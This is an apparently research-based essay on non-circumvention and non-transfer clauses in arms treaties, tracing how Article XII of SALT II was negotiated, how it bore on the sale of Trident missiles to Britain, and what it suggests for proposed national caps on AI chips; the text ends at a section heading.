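# Non-circumvention clauses in arms treaties and the relocation of AI chips to allied countries

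## Background: arms caps, third states and AI chips

Arms control treaties usually limit what each party itself may hold, and a party can weaken such a limit by placing the limited weapons with a friendly country. For example, two rivals might agree to hold no more than 100 missile launchers each. If both reach 100 and one then builds 20 more and sells them to an ally, both are still within the limit, but the other rival now faces 120 launchers instead of 100. In legal terms, the ally is a third state, a country that is not a party to the treaty. The treaty puts no duties on it, so any rule against the sale has to bind the seller.

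Whether the seller has evaded the limit depends largely on who controls the 20 launchers afterwards. If the ally alone decides when to fire them, the seller has strengthened an ally but gained no launchers of its own. If the seller keeps a say in their use, they are in effect an uncounted part of its own force. The rival may not care much which is true, since the missiles can reach it either way. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this problem in the 1970s. It also arises in proposals to limit the specialised chips used for artificial intelligence, because a company can ship them abroad and keep using them from home.

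### What SALT II limited

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969. In May 1972 the first round produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Talks on a fuller replacement for the Interim Agreement began that November. According to the negotiating history archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted equal numbers for both sides, a start on reductions and some restraint on new kinds of weapon. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

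The treaty mainly counted launchers, meaning the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles. Each side was to check the other's numbers with its own satellites and sensors, and a silo is much easier to photograph than a missile in storage. Heavy bombers counted too: the B-52 and B-1 on the American side, and the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types on the Soviet side. The treaty text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets four ceilings, the same for both countries, each covering a subset of the weapons under the one before it.

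| Ceiling for each country | Arms that counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 | Launchers of long-range land-based missiles, launchers of submarine missiles, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles on aircraft |
| 1,320 | Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, multiple-warhead ballistic missiles on aircraft, and heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | The same, without the bombers |
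| 820 | Launchers of land-based multiple-warhead missiles |

"Multiple-warhead missiles" here means missiles whose warheads can fly to separate targets. The lower total of 2,250 was to apply from 1 January 1981, and each side had until the end of that year to finish dismantling the surplus.

Two features of this scheme matter for allies. First, a land-based missile counted only if its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the two countries' mainlands, and a bomber counted only if it belonged to a heavy type. A smaller aircraft at a base in Europe therefore fell outside the treaty even if it could reach Soviet cities. Second, SALT II limited the number of launchers but not the number of missiles built for silos and submarines. Giving an ally a counted launcher would not by itself have removed it from the total, because Article VI kept arms in the total until their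 owner dismantled or destroyed them, or until both sides agreed on another procedure. But a missile that an ally loaded into its own submarine counted toward neither side's total.

Some of the ceilings were also loose when the two leaders signed them. Ronald Reagan, Carter's successor, made this one of his main complaints in his *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986). By Reagan's figures, the United States had 550 launchers for land-based multiple-warhead missiles in 1979 and the Soviet Union had about 600, against a ceiling of 820. By 1986 Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of both the 820 and the 1,200 limits. Reagan was arguing against the treaty and chose the numbers accordingly, but they matter for circumvention because a country well below a ceiling has little reason to place weapons abroad to get around it.

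### A treaty that both sides observed and neither ratified

SALT II never entered into force because it was never ratified. Carter sent it to the Senate on 22 June 1979. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate, which never resumed. Reagan later maintained that the treaty would have been defeated anyway.

According to FAS, each signatory still legally had to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear that it would not become a party. Carter also announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut the agreements on the same condition. In 1984 and 1985 Reagan accused Moscow of breaking its commitment, but he gave up a missile submarine, the USS *Sam Rayburn*,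 to keep the arrangement going a little longer.

The arrangement ended on 27 May 1986, when Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. He charged the Soviet Union with deploying a forbidden second new type of land-based missile, the SS-25, and with encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests in ways that hindered verification. The United States still kept to the limits until near the end of the year, when it was due to equip its 131st B-52 for cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if both sides had ratified it. Because they had not, its ceilings and its rule on circumvention, Article XII, only ever rested on political commitments that either side could drop by announcing it.

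### Why Moscow counted allies and Washington did not

In the 1970s, Britain and France, both American allies, had their own nuclear weapons. The United States also kept nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe and on carriers. Negotiators called these American weapons forward-based systems. They could strike Soviet territory from where they were stationed but lacked the range to do so from the United States. The Soviet Union had no equivalent near the United States because its allies were its own neighbours.

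The two sides disagreed from the start about whether the talks should cover such weapons. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, Soviet negotiators wanted to call "strategic" any weapon of either country that could reach the other's territory. That would have included the American bombers in Europe but not the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. The American negotiators wanted to count only intercontinental weapons, which would have excluded both. They argued that the forward-based forces existed to offset those Soviet missiles and aircraft, and that bargaining them away would damage commitments to allies.

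British and French forces raised a further difficulty, since they did not belong to the United States. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces a declaration of 17 May 1972 in which the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, tried to have them counted. The Soviet Union would accept a combined total of up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, leaving nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies went beyond the numbers they had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would have the right to a matching increase. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected the reasoning a week later. Both men repeated their positions on 26 May, the day of signature, without reaching agreement. Had Washington accepted the principle, the balance between the superpowers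 would have depended partly on British and French decisions, since any submarine those countries built beyond the agreed numbers would have entitled Moscow to another one.

The Interim Agreement gave the Soviet Union a higher ceiling on submarines, 62 against 44, but Semenov described this as only partial compensation. Brezhnev returned to the subject with the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, in 1974. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record of the meeting, Brezhnev produced a map showing more than half of the European part of the Soviet Union within range of American bases and ships. Kissinger objected that the submarines on the map were already counted. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko answered that the weapons were still aimed at the Soviet Union, whether they were on submarines or carrier-based aircraft.

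The Soviet side nonetheless gave way on the numbers when Brezhnev met President Gerald Ford at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the summit, Brezhnev said that the two sides had earlier agreed to leave forward-based systems aside. When Ford said Congress would accept nothing short of equal totals, Gromyko replied that Soviet leaders would face questions too, about American bases in Europe, French and British nuclear weapons, and American submarines in Western European ports. Ford offered to give up the submarine base at Rota, Spain, in the mid-1980s. The two leaders then settled on 2,400 launchers and bombers each, 1,320 of them with multiple warheads, with no allowance for either side's allies.

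This made transfers to allies matter more to Moscow. Moscow might tolerate equal ceilings that ignored British and French weapons while those forces stayed small and home-grown, but the ceilings would look much worse if the United States, having reached its own ceiling, could supply the next generation of British or French missiles.

### Non-transfer and non-circumvention clauses

A treaty can deal with this danger through a non-transfer clause, which forbids giving or selling the limited items to other states, or a non-circumvention clause, which forbids defeating the treaty's limits by indirect means but does not list the forbidden acts. Article XII of SALT II is a non-circumvention clause, in which each party promises "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", through other countries or in any other way. Soviet negotiators accepted it after asking for a ban on transfers. Negotiators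 treated the two clauses as separate articles. A Ford administration options paper in the Ford Library proposes deleting "non-circumvention and non-transfer articles" from the draft treaty and postponing both issues.

A non-transfer clause and a non-circumvention clause can treat the same sale differently. Suppose a party sells submarine missiles to an ally that already has missile submarines and wants to replace its ageing stock one for one, as the United States later did with Britain and the Trident missile. If a non-transfer clause covers such missiles, the sale is a breach regardless of the number sold, the motive or who gives the order to fire. Under a non-circumvention clause, the other party has to show that the sale defeats the treaty's limits. The seller can argue that it has the same number of launchers as before, and that its ally had a nuclear force long before anyone drafted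 the treaty. The other party can argue that it now faces a stronger force than the bargain allowed for, and the clause's wording allows either reading.

A broad rule against circumvention can also work better than a plain ban on transfers. If a party quietly sends crews to operate launchers that its ally built for itself, it has transferred no limited item, so the ban doesn't cover the arrangement. A rule against circumvention at least gives the other side a provision to invoke. But its breadth makes its scope uncertain, and the uncertainty tends to favour whichever party wants to go ahead with a deal.

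### AI chips and national caps

An AI chip, such as the H200 made by the American company Nvidia, is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Operators usually install these chips by the thousand in data centres. A national cap would limit the number of AI chips, or the total computing power, counted against one country, much as SALT II limited launchers. It is harder to decide which country a chip counts against than it is for a missile, because a user in one country can run a data centre in another over a network. A chip's host, owner and user may therefore belong to three different states, and a cap could apply to any of them.

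The detailed proposals so far stop just short of a national cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full treaty text, limits the number of calculations used in a training run and relies on tracking chips to enforce the limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only parties own or operate certain AI chips, under international supervision. Third states would get none, while the draft's article on chip production presumes approval for sales within party states, on the ground that chips last only a few years. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Salib argues that Beijing will refuse any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second, which echoes the demand for equality at Vladivostok. The National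 Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects this approach as a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. That objection is strongest against limits on AI models, since chips are physical objects and the institute itself lists computing power among the inputs over which countries compete.

No national cap on AI chips is in force as of early December 2026. The closest equivalents are American export controls, which a single government imposes and can withdraw. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but President Donald Trump scrapped it in May 2025. A later rule limits shipments to China to half of each chip's American sales, which would still allow nearly 900,000 chips of H200 strength, according to an estimate in Lawfare. In September 2026, Trump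 rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of advanced models, and the executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026).

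## How a Soviet ban on transfers became Article XII of SALT II

To prevent transfers to allies, the Soviet delegation to the SALT talks asked in 1975 for a broad rule against circumvention and an outright ban on supplying strategic arms to other countries. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979 included a shortened version of the rule and omitted the ban. The United States got the ban dropped fairly easily but had more trouble with the rule, because its own allies feared such a clause.

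### The two Soviet articles of 1975

The delegations in Geneva worked from a joint draft that put disputed passages in brackets, with a small 1 marking American proposals and a small 2 marking Soviet ones. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* includes the version of 13 November 1975. In that version, Article XIII, on circumvention, and Article XIV, on transfers, are entirely Soviet proposals, with no American alternative to either.

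Under Article XIII, each side would avoid actions that could lead to the agreement's provisions "being weakened or circumvented through a third state or third states", or in any other manner. A party could therefore complain if the other's conduct might weaken a limit, even if it had not got round one. The article's opening words, about ensuring the agreement's "viability and effectiveness", closely follow those of the article in the 1972 ABM Treaty that bans transfers of missile defence systems to other states.

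Article XIV was more specific and would have barred each side from transferring strategic offensive arms to other states or helping them develop such arms, in particular by handing over components, technical descriptions or blueprints. If an ally had built its own missile from American drawings, the United States would have been in breach just as if it had sold the finished weapon. The ban would have constrained almost only the United States, since no Soviet ally had strategic nuclear weapons of its own. Doyle (2015), in *A Foregone Conclusion*, a history of the British purchase of Trident based on government archives, notes that such a clause could have stopped even American help with maintaining the Polaris submarine missiles that Britain already had.

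The draft article did not list the weapons it covered, so its reach depended on what the rest of the agreement treated as strategic. The two sides disagreed about that too. Soviet negotiators wanted to count air-to-surface missiles with a range above 600 kilometres when heavy bombers carried them, and to ban cruise missiles (pilotless weapons that fly on wings like small aircraft) of that range at sea. Had they succeeded, the transfer ban would presumably also have covered these missiles. Several NATO governments soon began to think they might need such missiles.

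The Soviet side presented its revised Article XIII on 22 August 1975. In private talks the same day, its chief negotiator, Semenov, asked the American side to declare that it would not build up the nuclear systems that could reach Soviet territory "due to their geographical deployment", and that it would take steps to reduce them. These were the forward-based systems that Ford and Brezhnev had left out of the count at Vladivostok nine months earlier. The United States still owned its aircraft in West Germany and commanded their crews, so it had not transferred them to a third state in any ordinary sense. By tying such aircraft to the article on circumvention, the Soviet side treated them as another way to get around the ceiling.

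A week later Semenov tried to get the subject onto the agenda for the next round of talks. Under his proposal for Article XVI, the two sides would start negotiating further limits in 1977, and the Soviet side would then raise both forward-based systems and nuclear weapons in third countries. The American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, accepted the idea of further talks but told the Soviet delegation on 11 September that the United States did not agree to include either topic. Washington had refused to deal with allied and forward-based weapons in either this treaty or a later one, which gave Moscow more reason to insist on a clause now.

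The American proposal to delete Articles XIII and XIV and postpone both issues was part of a wider plan to sign what the two sides had already settled. A new protocol would commit them to keep negotiating about the rest, with the goal of a further agreement before the Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977. Limits on cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range would be postponed, as would limits on the Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range the two sides disputed. The plan left open a later rule on circumvention, but in the meantime the main limits would have been in force while the United States remained free to supply its allies, and Moscow would have received nothing specific in return. Ford left office in January 1977 without a treaty.

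### Gromyko's demand in March 1977

In March 1977 President Carter's Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, took two written proposals to Moscow. The bolder one would have cut the overall ceiling from 2,400 to between 1,800 and 2,000. The other kept the Vladivostok numbers and put off the questions of cruise missiles and the Backfire. Neither mentioned transfers or circumvention.

The Soviet record of the 28 March meeting appears in the University of Maryland's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). Gromyko complained that each new American administration seemed ready to throw away what the last one had agreed. He then raised a matter of "exceptional importance" and asked for the same two obligations as in 1975, not to weaken or circumvent the agreement through other governments or by any other means, and not to transfer offensive strategic weapons to third states.

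Gromyko went on to say that, while the agreement lasted, the United States must not expand its forward-based nuclear forces and must take measures to reduce them. Semenov had asked the United States to commit to this in a separate declaration, but Gromyko introduced it with the words "in particular", as if it followed from the clause itself. This is the clearest statement of how Moscow understood circumvention during the negotiations. The reading is very wide, because a general clause would have restricted the weapons that Soviet leaders had agreed to leave out of the numerical limits.

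Gromyko also complained that when the subject came up, American representatives usually gave "an indefinite smile" and would not discuss it. He wondered aloud whether the Soviet side had sold itself short by letting the matter drop, and whether to reopen it. He was warning, too, that if Washington wanted to keep forward-based systems out of the totals, it would have to give Moscow something on third states. The transcript is Soviet and may flatter his performance, but its substance agrees with what American officials had noted about Semenov's instructions in 1975.

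The Soviet leadership rejected Vance's proposals, and Gromyko denounced the plan for deep cuts at a press conference. By May the two governments had settled on a less ambitious, three-part structure. A treaty would run to 1985 with limits close to those agreed at Vladivostok, a protocol of two or three years would restrict weapons on which they could not yet reach a lasting agreement, and a statement of principles would guide the next round of talks. Cruise missiles went into the protocol. The question of circumvention remained open and was now tied to cruise missiles.

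### The general formula and the fallback

The Carter administration was never likely to accept a transfer ban, which Doyle describes as a severe restriction on defence cooperation throughout NATO. A promise not to circumvent the treaty was harder to refuse, because refusing could raise suspicion that a government planned to do so.

The decision to offer something was made in the Special Coordination Committee, the White House body where the secretaries of state and defence and the national security adviser settled arms control policy. According to a summary of its 7 June meeting in the CIA's files (1977), the officials asked their staff for possible approaches and draft language so that Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, could consult the allies. Doyle recounts that later that month Warnke told the committee the United States would need some kind of non-circumvention provision if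 it wanted a treaty at all, and the committee agreed.

After consulting NATO, the American side proposed a very general formula that did not mention circumvention through third countries. Moscow rejected it in the summer of 1977 and repeated its demand for specific commitments. Above all, it wanted the text to mention other countries. The objection is understandable because states must already carry out treaties in good faith, and a bare promise not to circumvent one adds little to that duty.

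The administration had a fallback ready, which added the words "through any other state". On a strict reading, these words changed nothing, because a promise not to circumvent a treaty already covers doing so with an ally's help. But they made it harder to argue that the clause did not apply to dealings with allies. British officials saw the danger at once, and one wrote that any such clause would give Moscow "a peg on which they can hang claims, however unjustified".

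NATO had approved the fallback for use at an appropriate time, but Washington did not hurry to offer it. After a committee meeting on 22 November, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the delegation to hold to its existing position (Brzezinski 1977, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*). Its chairman might later ask the Soviets informally whether the fallback would be an acceptable compromise. The delegation was not to discuss the possibility with them in any way until a first round of four-power talks had taken place and Washington had authorised it.

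This secrecy was tactical, because once Soviet negotiators heard the fallback, they would treat it as the minimum and bargain for more. The allies, meanwhile, had accepted the wording in principle but still had no settled account of what it would allow the United States to give them.

### Allied fears about cruise missiles

The allies worried most about cruise missiles. In his talks with Vance, Gromyko had asked for a complete ban on land-based and sea-based cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The United States resisted a permanent ban but offered a temporary one. By November 1977 the planned protocol seemed likely to bar both sides from deploying cruise missiles of that range for three years, except on heavy bombers.

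Such a ban by itself bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, but combined with a rule against circumvention through other states, it could also affect West Germany or Britain. If the United States promised not to deploy a certain missile and then gave the same missile to an ally, Moscow would have a very clear case of circumvention. John Hunt, the British cabinet secretary, also expected Moscow to press for an extension when the three years were up, so the temporary restriction might become permanent.

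European governments had become interested in cruise missiles because of the SS-20, a new Soviet intermediate-range missile. It was mobile, accurate and aimed at targets in Europe, and NATO had nothing comparable in Western Europe. SALT II would not limit it because it could not reach the United States. Gromyko told Vance in March 1977 that it was not strategic and that he would object categorically to discussing it. The separate talks on conventional forces in Central Europe did not cover it either. West German officials therefore saw the Americans bargaining over a weapon that might counter the SS-20, while the SS-20 itself was not under negotiation.

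In June 1977 West German officials told the Americans that they wanted no restrictions on cruise missiles. The American officials replied that they saw no gap. But when Brzezinski asked at the committee meeting of 7 June how well the allies understood the American position on cruise missiles, the discussion suggested that they did not understand it. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, was about to meet NATO ministers in Ottawa. According to the CIA summary, he said that the United States had to avoid encouraging the allies on cruise missiles without seeming to hold back or to suggest that the weapon would be of no use to them.

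This balance proved hard to keep. During consultations in October, American officials said that existing weapons already covered the targets in western Russia and Eastern Europe, so they saw no military need for long-range cruise missiles in Europe. The Europeans answered that they needed time to decide, though they thought cruise missiles might replace older systems as Soviet defences improved. On 28 October the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, made the quarrel public in a speech in London. He argued that Soviet superiority in European nuclear weapons, combined with parity between the superpowers, could make the United States less willing to respond to an attack on its allies. Three weeks later Brown reported to Carter that the talks had somewhat reassured the allies, but that they still worried that SALT was dealing with the American-Soviet part of the nuclear problem just as the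 European part was growing.

By December the fear about transfers had reached the American public. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* dates this to the NATO ministerial meeting early that month, when Europeans were mainly concerned that the agreements might bar the transfer of American cruise missile technology to the allies.

Legally, the fear was somewhat exaggerated. A non-circumvention clause can apply only while there is a provision to circumvent. Once the protocol had lapsed, the United States could have deployed land-based cruise missiles itself, so it is hard to see how giving them to an ally would have circumvented anything. But Hunt thought that even without a strict clause, the Americans would hesitate on political grounds to give allies a weapon they had agreed not to deploy themselves. A limit between two powers can therefore restrict a third country's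 supplies even if the treaty does not forbid the transfer, because the supplier wants to avoid a political dispute.

### Bonn's consent and the interpretive statement

West Germany's agreement mattered most, and relations with Bonn were poor. That winter Carter and Schmidt were at odds over the neutron bomb, a nuclear warhead with reduced blast that would kill people but leave buildings standing. Carter said he would produce it only if European governments first promised to deploy it. Schmidt thought the United States should make the production decision itself rather than push it onto its allies. Doyle quotes a judgement that the impasse threatened to tear NATO apart. With that dispute unresolved, it would have been risky for the administration to force an unwelcome treaty clause on West Germany.

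On 6 March 1978 the Special Coordination Committee agreed instead that the United States would issue an interpretive statement when it signed the treaty, explaining to the allies what the clause meant for cooperation with them. In late March West German officials said that they would still prefer no clause, but could accept the fallback if the statement came with it. American officials then turned to France, Britain and Belgium, which also agreed.

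British officials had been lobbying hard because they wanted to keep open every option for replacing Polaris. Doyle argues, however, that the solution came from a worry that several allies shared, and that Bonn's concern carried particular weight in Washington. The administration meant the statement to reassure the whole alliance that the United States could go on arming it, and did not design it around any one sale.

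The weakness of this arrangement was that the two superpowers would have no agreed text explaining what the clause meant. The allies would have a statement that cooperation could continue, and the Soviet Union would have a treaty article that mentioned other states. The timing of the statement still suited Washington. If American negotiators had presented it in Geneva, the Soviet delegation would have objected or asked for a statement of its own, and the two sides would have gone back to arguing about transfers.

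### The exchange of 20 April 1978

Vance met Gromyko privately in Moscow on the evening of 20 April 1978. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, his report that night, covers the non-circumvention clause in two sentences. Gromyko accepted the fallback language, then argued that they must agree on what it meant. Vance answered only that "the language speaks for itself" and that the United States would not circumvent the agreement.

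Another part of the same conversation makes clear that the reply was a deliberate refusal. When the two men discussed limits on new types of missile, Vance insisted that everything depended on a satisfactory agreed definition of "new type". American negotiators knew how much depended on definitions and pressed for them on most subjects, but on circumvention they had an interest in avoiding one. A definition that Gromyko could accept would probably have restricted transfers to allies, while one that protected such transfers would have shown Moscow that the clause gave it very little.

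Gromyko's reason for letting the point go is less clear, and Vance recorded no explanation. The two sides were close on other questions that evening. Gromyko accepted the American figure of 1,200 for launchers of multiple-warhead missiles on condition that the United States accept an overall total of 2,250, and Vance came away convinced that the Soviet leaders wanted an agreement. Since 1977 Gromyko had also gained a reference to other states, which the first American formula had left out, and he could interpret the wording his own way, as the Americans could.

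Vance reported in a telegram the next day that Gromyko had reaffirmed the wording. Both sides had stressed, however, that no point was settled until all were, and Gromyko had added that if the American press reported otherwise, his government would feel compelled to correct it publicly. The treaty was signed in Vienna fourteen months later, with the reference to other states still in it.

### What Article XII forbids

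The final text is in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979). Article XII is a single sentence. To keep the treaty viable and effective, each side promises that it will not circumvent the treaty's provisions, whether "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The table compares this wording with the earlier versions.

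| Text | Conduct it rules out | Reference to other states | Ban on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Articles XIII and XIV, 1975 | Actions that could lead to the agreement being weakened or circumvented | "Through a third state or third states" | Yes, including components and blueprints |
| First American formula, 1977 | Circumvention, in very general terms | None | No |
| Article XII, 1979 | Circumvention of the treaty's provisions | "Through any other state or states" | No |

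Besides the transfer ban, the Soviet text lost two elements that would have made complaints much easier. The first was the word "weakened". Selling modern missiles to an ally might well weaken a treaty, by making its ceilings a poorer guide to the forces the other party faces, without breaching any limit. The second was the phrase about actions that "could lead to" circumvention. This phrase in the 1975 draft would have let a party protest against a blueprint because of the missile that might one day be built from it, whereas Article XII requires a party to show that the other is circumventing the treaty.

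Article XII covers only circumvention of the treaty's provisions, so the details of the limits matter. Article IV, for example, forbids each party to start building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. If the United States paid an ally to dig silos and kept control of the missiles inside them, it would be circumventing that provision through another state, and it is hard to think of a reading of Article XII that would excuse it. A party also could not in good faith have an ally build weapons that the treaty bans outright, such as long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships, and take the benefit.

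Missiles for an ally's own submarines are a harder case. Since the treaty caps launchers and has no provision on the forces of third states, a seller can argue that it has circumvented nothing. The buyer's motives or its dependence on the seller might change that conclusion, but Article XII does not specify what weight to give them, or whether a party must intend to evade a limit. In ordinary speech "circumvent" suggests deliberate evasion, which would help a seller that could point to a long-standing programme of cooperation. The words "in any other manner" instead support a test based on effects. They also cover conduct that involves no other state, and Moscow could have cited them to support Gromyko's earlier argument that an American build-up of forward-based aircraft would evade the ceilings.

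The rest of the treaty does little to clarify Article XII. Both governments signed notes on most of the treaty's disputed terms, under the headings "Agreed Statements" and "Common Understandings". One of these defines a "significant increase" in test launchers as 15 per cent or more. Two Agreed Statements and three Common Understandings explain the paragraph against deliberate concealment. Article XII has no such notes, and it has no exception for existing cooperation of the kind later treaties adopted.

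The next two articles are relevant but do not settle the question. Article XIII, which both sides had accepted by 1975, forbids each party to assume international obligations that conflict with the treaty. A contract to supply an ally would breach it only if the supply itself broke the treaty, and that still depends on Article XII. Article XIV commits the parties to prompt negotiations on further limits and reductions. It does not mention forward-based systems or nuclear weapons in third countries, the two topics that Semenov had wanted to raise.

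A party that suspected circumvention could take the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two governments set up in 1972. Under Article XVII, the commission was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It had no independent members who could rule on a dispute. If the two sides still disagreed, the complaining party could protest, hold up the next treaty or withdraw.

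### The American reading

Before Gromyko accepted the wording, American officials had given allied governments a fair idea of how they interpreted it. In March 1978 British officials asked the State Department whether the agreement would flatly prohibit anything. According to Doyle, the Americans answered that the United States could not transfer to a third state a system that the agreement itself prohibited. They said that existing agreements with Britain would not be affected, and that they would consider specific new requests case by case, in light of policy and circumstances at the time.

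On this reading, a party may not transfer weapons that the treaty forbids it to have. The rule is narrower than a transfer ban because it does not cover weapons that the treaty only limits in number, including submarine missiles of types that the United States could deploy within its ceilings. It also does not commit a party to supply its allies with anything. A transfer that the treaty allowed could still be unwise or do too much damage to relations with Moscow.

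Even so, officials in Washington were not always confident in applying the clause. In October 1978 the British asked whether the United States could sell them long-range cruise missiles for aircraft, or share the technology. Brzezinski told Carter in a weekly report that the American side had "ducked a response". He called the provision "the non-transfer clause in SALT", although American negotiators had spent three years keeping it from becoming one. He may have been writing loosely, but if the president's own adviser could call it that, it was understandable for Soviet officials to hope that the clause covered transfers.

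By the autumn of 1979 the allies had American assurances about the clause. On 25 October, Lord Mottistone asked in the British Parliament whether the government was satisfied with those "over Article 12 of SALT II regarding circumvention", and Lord Trefgarne replied for the government that British interests were safeguarded (Hansard, 1979). The assurances showed London how the United States would read the clause and gave a later American administration a reason to keep to that reading. They could not bind the Soviet Union, which had asked for a shared meaning and not obtained one. Britain was about to ask for a large new form of American help, and Hunt had warned two years earlier that there was "no absolute legal assurance" that the clause would permit new forms of help.

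## The sale of Trident missiles to Britain

Britain asked for that help in July 1980, when Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher wrote to Carter requesting Trident missiles for a new fleet of British submarines. Her request was a practical test of Article XII because SALT II counted the launchers of Trident missiles on American submarines but not on British ones. The sale would give an ally a force that would have counted against the American limit if the United States had built it for itself.

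### The Polaris precedent

By the time it bought Trident, Britain had depended on American missiles for two decades. *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, a study of the Trident deals and arms control, traces this dependence to 1960, when the British government cancelled Blue Streak, its last home-grown missile, after President Dwight Eisenhower offered it an American one called Skybolt. The United States then cancelled Skybolt. At a meeting in Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962, President John F. Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris submarine missiles instead, and the two governments set out the terms in the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963.

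Under that agreement, the United States sold Britain the missiles and related equipment and continued to provide spare parts and maintenance. Britain designed and built the four submarines and the nuclear warheads. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force* (1980), a public memorandum explaining the choice of Trident, the United Kingdom owned the whole force and its government alone would make the final decision to use it. Unless supreme national interests required otherwise, Britain committed the force to NATO, whose supreme commander in Europe planned its targets.

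John Hunt, the British cabinet secretary, later noted that arms control had been "scarcely a factor" at Nassau, but by 1973 it had become one. The British were then interested in Poseidon, the American missile that succeeded Polaris and could send its warheads to separate targets. According to Burr (2021), *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*, the Nixon administration held back, partly because it would have needed to go to Congress and partly because sharing the technology would have complicated the talks with Moscow. U. Alexis Johnson, later the chief American SALT negotiator, warned Kissinger that the sale could raise concerns about transfers. Britain developed its own improvement to the Polaris warhead, later called Chevaline. No agreement then restricted transfers of offensive missiles, so the Nixon administration's restraint was political.

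### What American officials told London in 1978

By the late 1970s, Britain wanted the Trident I missile, also known as the C-4. It could carry up to eight separately targeted warheads over at least 4,000 nautical miles, which would let a submarine hide in a much larger area of ocean. In the March 1978 consultation, after hearing that the United States could not transfer a system the treaty prohibited, British officials listed the areas in which they wanted to keep the right to receive transfers, including anything related to a successor to Polaris. According to Doyle's account of the American record, the State Department officials promised only a case-by-case review, but added that the United States would not be "precluded from assisting in the modernization of this force".

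The British then asked about Trident I by name. The officials replied that a transfer was "not necessarily precluded" but would be a major question. Washington would have to consider, among other things, the transfer's possible relationship to SALT, "with or without an explicit non-circumvention provision".

That last phrase suggests that the officials expected trouble however the clause was worded. The treaty would set a separate ceiling on multiple-warhead launchers, so selling multiple-warhead missiles to an ally would look awkward even if no article forbade it. The wording "not necessarily precluded" also did not commit the United States to the sale, since Carter could still refuse on political grounds.

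Trident I could pass the legal test because the treaty would limit its launchers but not ban the missile. A submarine-launched missile above the weight limit in Article IX would have failed it.

In a December 1978 study, two senior British officials, Anthony Duff and Ronald Mason, favoured Trident I but found it "difficult to judge" whether the United States would share its multiple-warhead technology. A version without it was a poor alternative, because redesigning the missile would at least double the cost and leave Britain with a worse missile that nobody else used. A month later, at a summit on Guadeloupe, Carter told Prime Minister James Callaghan that he saw "no objection" to supplying the full system. When Callaghan tried to get this in writing, Carter's reply did not mention Trident.

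### A distinction drawn in the Commons

On 11 July 1979, about three weeks after Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the Conservative MP Winston Churchill, grandson of the wartime prime minister, asked in the House of Commons whether Articles XII and XIII would rule out another deal like the one at Nassau, for missiles or for the technology to make them. According to Hansard (1979), the minister Sir Ian Gilmour replied that Carter had publicly said the treaty would not affect existing patterns of cooperation within the alliance or preclude cooperation in modernisation. Confidential exchanges had also satisfied the government that British interests were safe.

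Churchill then asked what the two articles did prevent, if they did not prevent the sale of strategic weapons to third countries. Gilmour answered that Churchill was "confusing the non-circumvention clause with a no-transfer clause". He said the 1972 treaty on missile defences had a no-transfer clause, and the United States had successfully resisted Soviet demands for one in SALT II.

Gilmour's distinction was sound, and it provided the main legal argument for the later sale. Moscow had failed to get a ban on transfers, so it could not claim that the clause it did get amounted to one. The Ministry of Defence made the same argument in 1980, adding that the United States clearly had its long cooperation with Britain in mind when it rejected the Soviet demand. But Gilmour did not answer the question of what Article XII would forbid, although American officials had given London at least one example,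 the transfer of a prohibited system. He may have avoided giving examples because Soviet and British critics would have judged the next arms deal against them.

### Why Carter delayed

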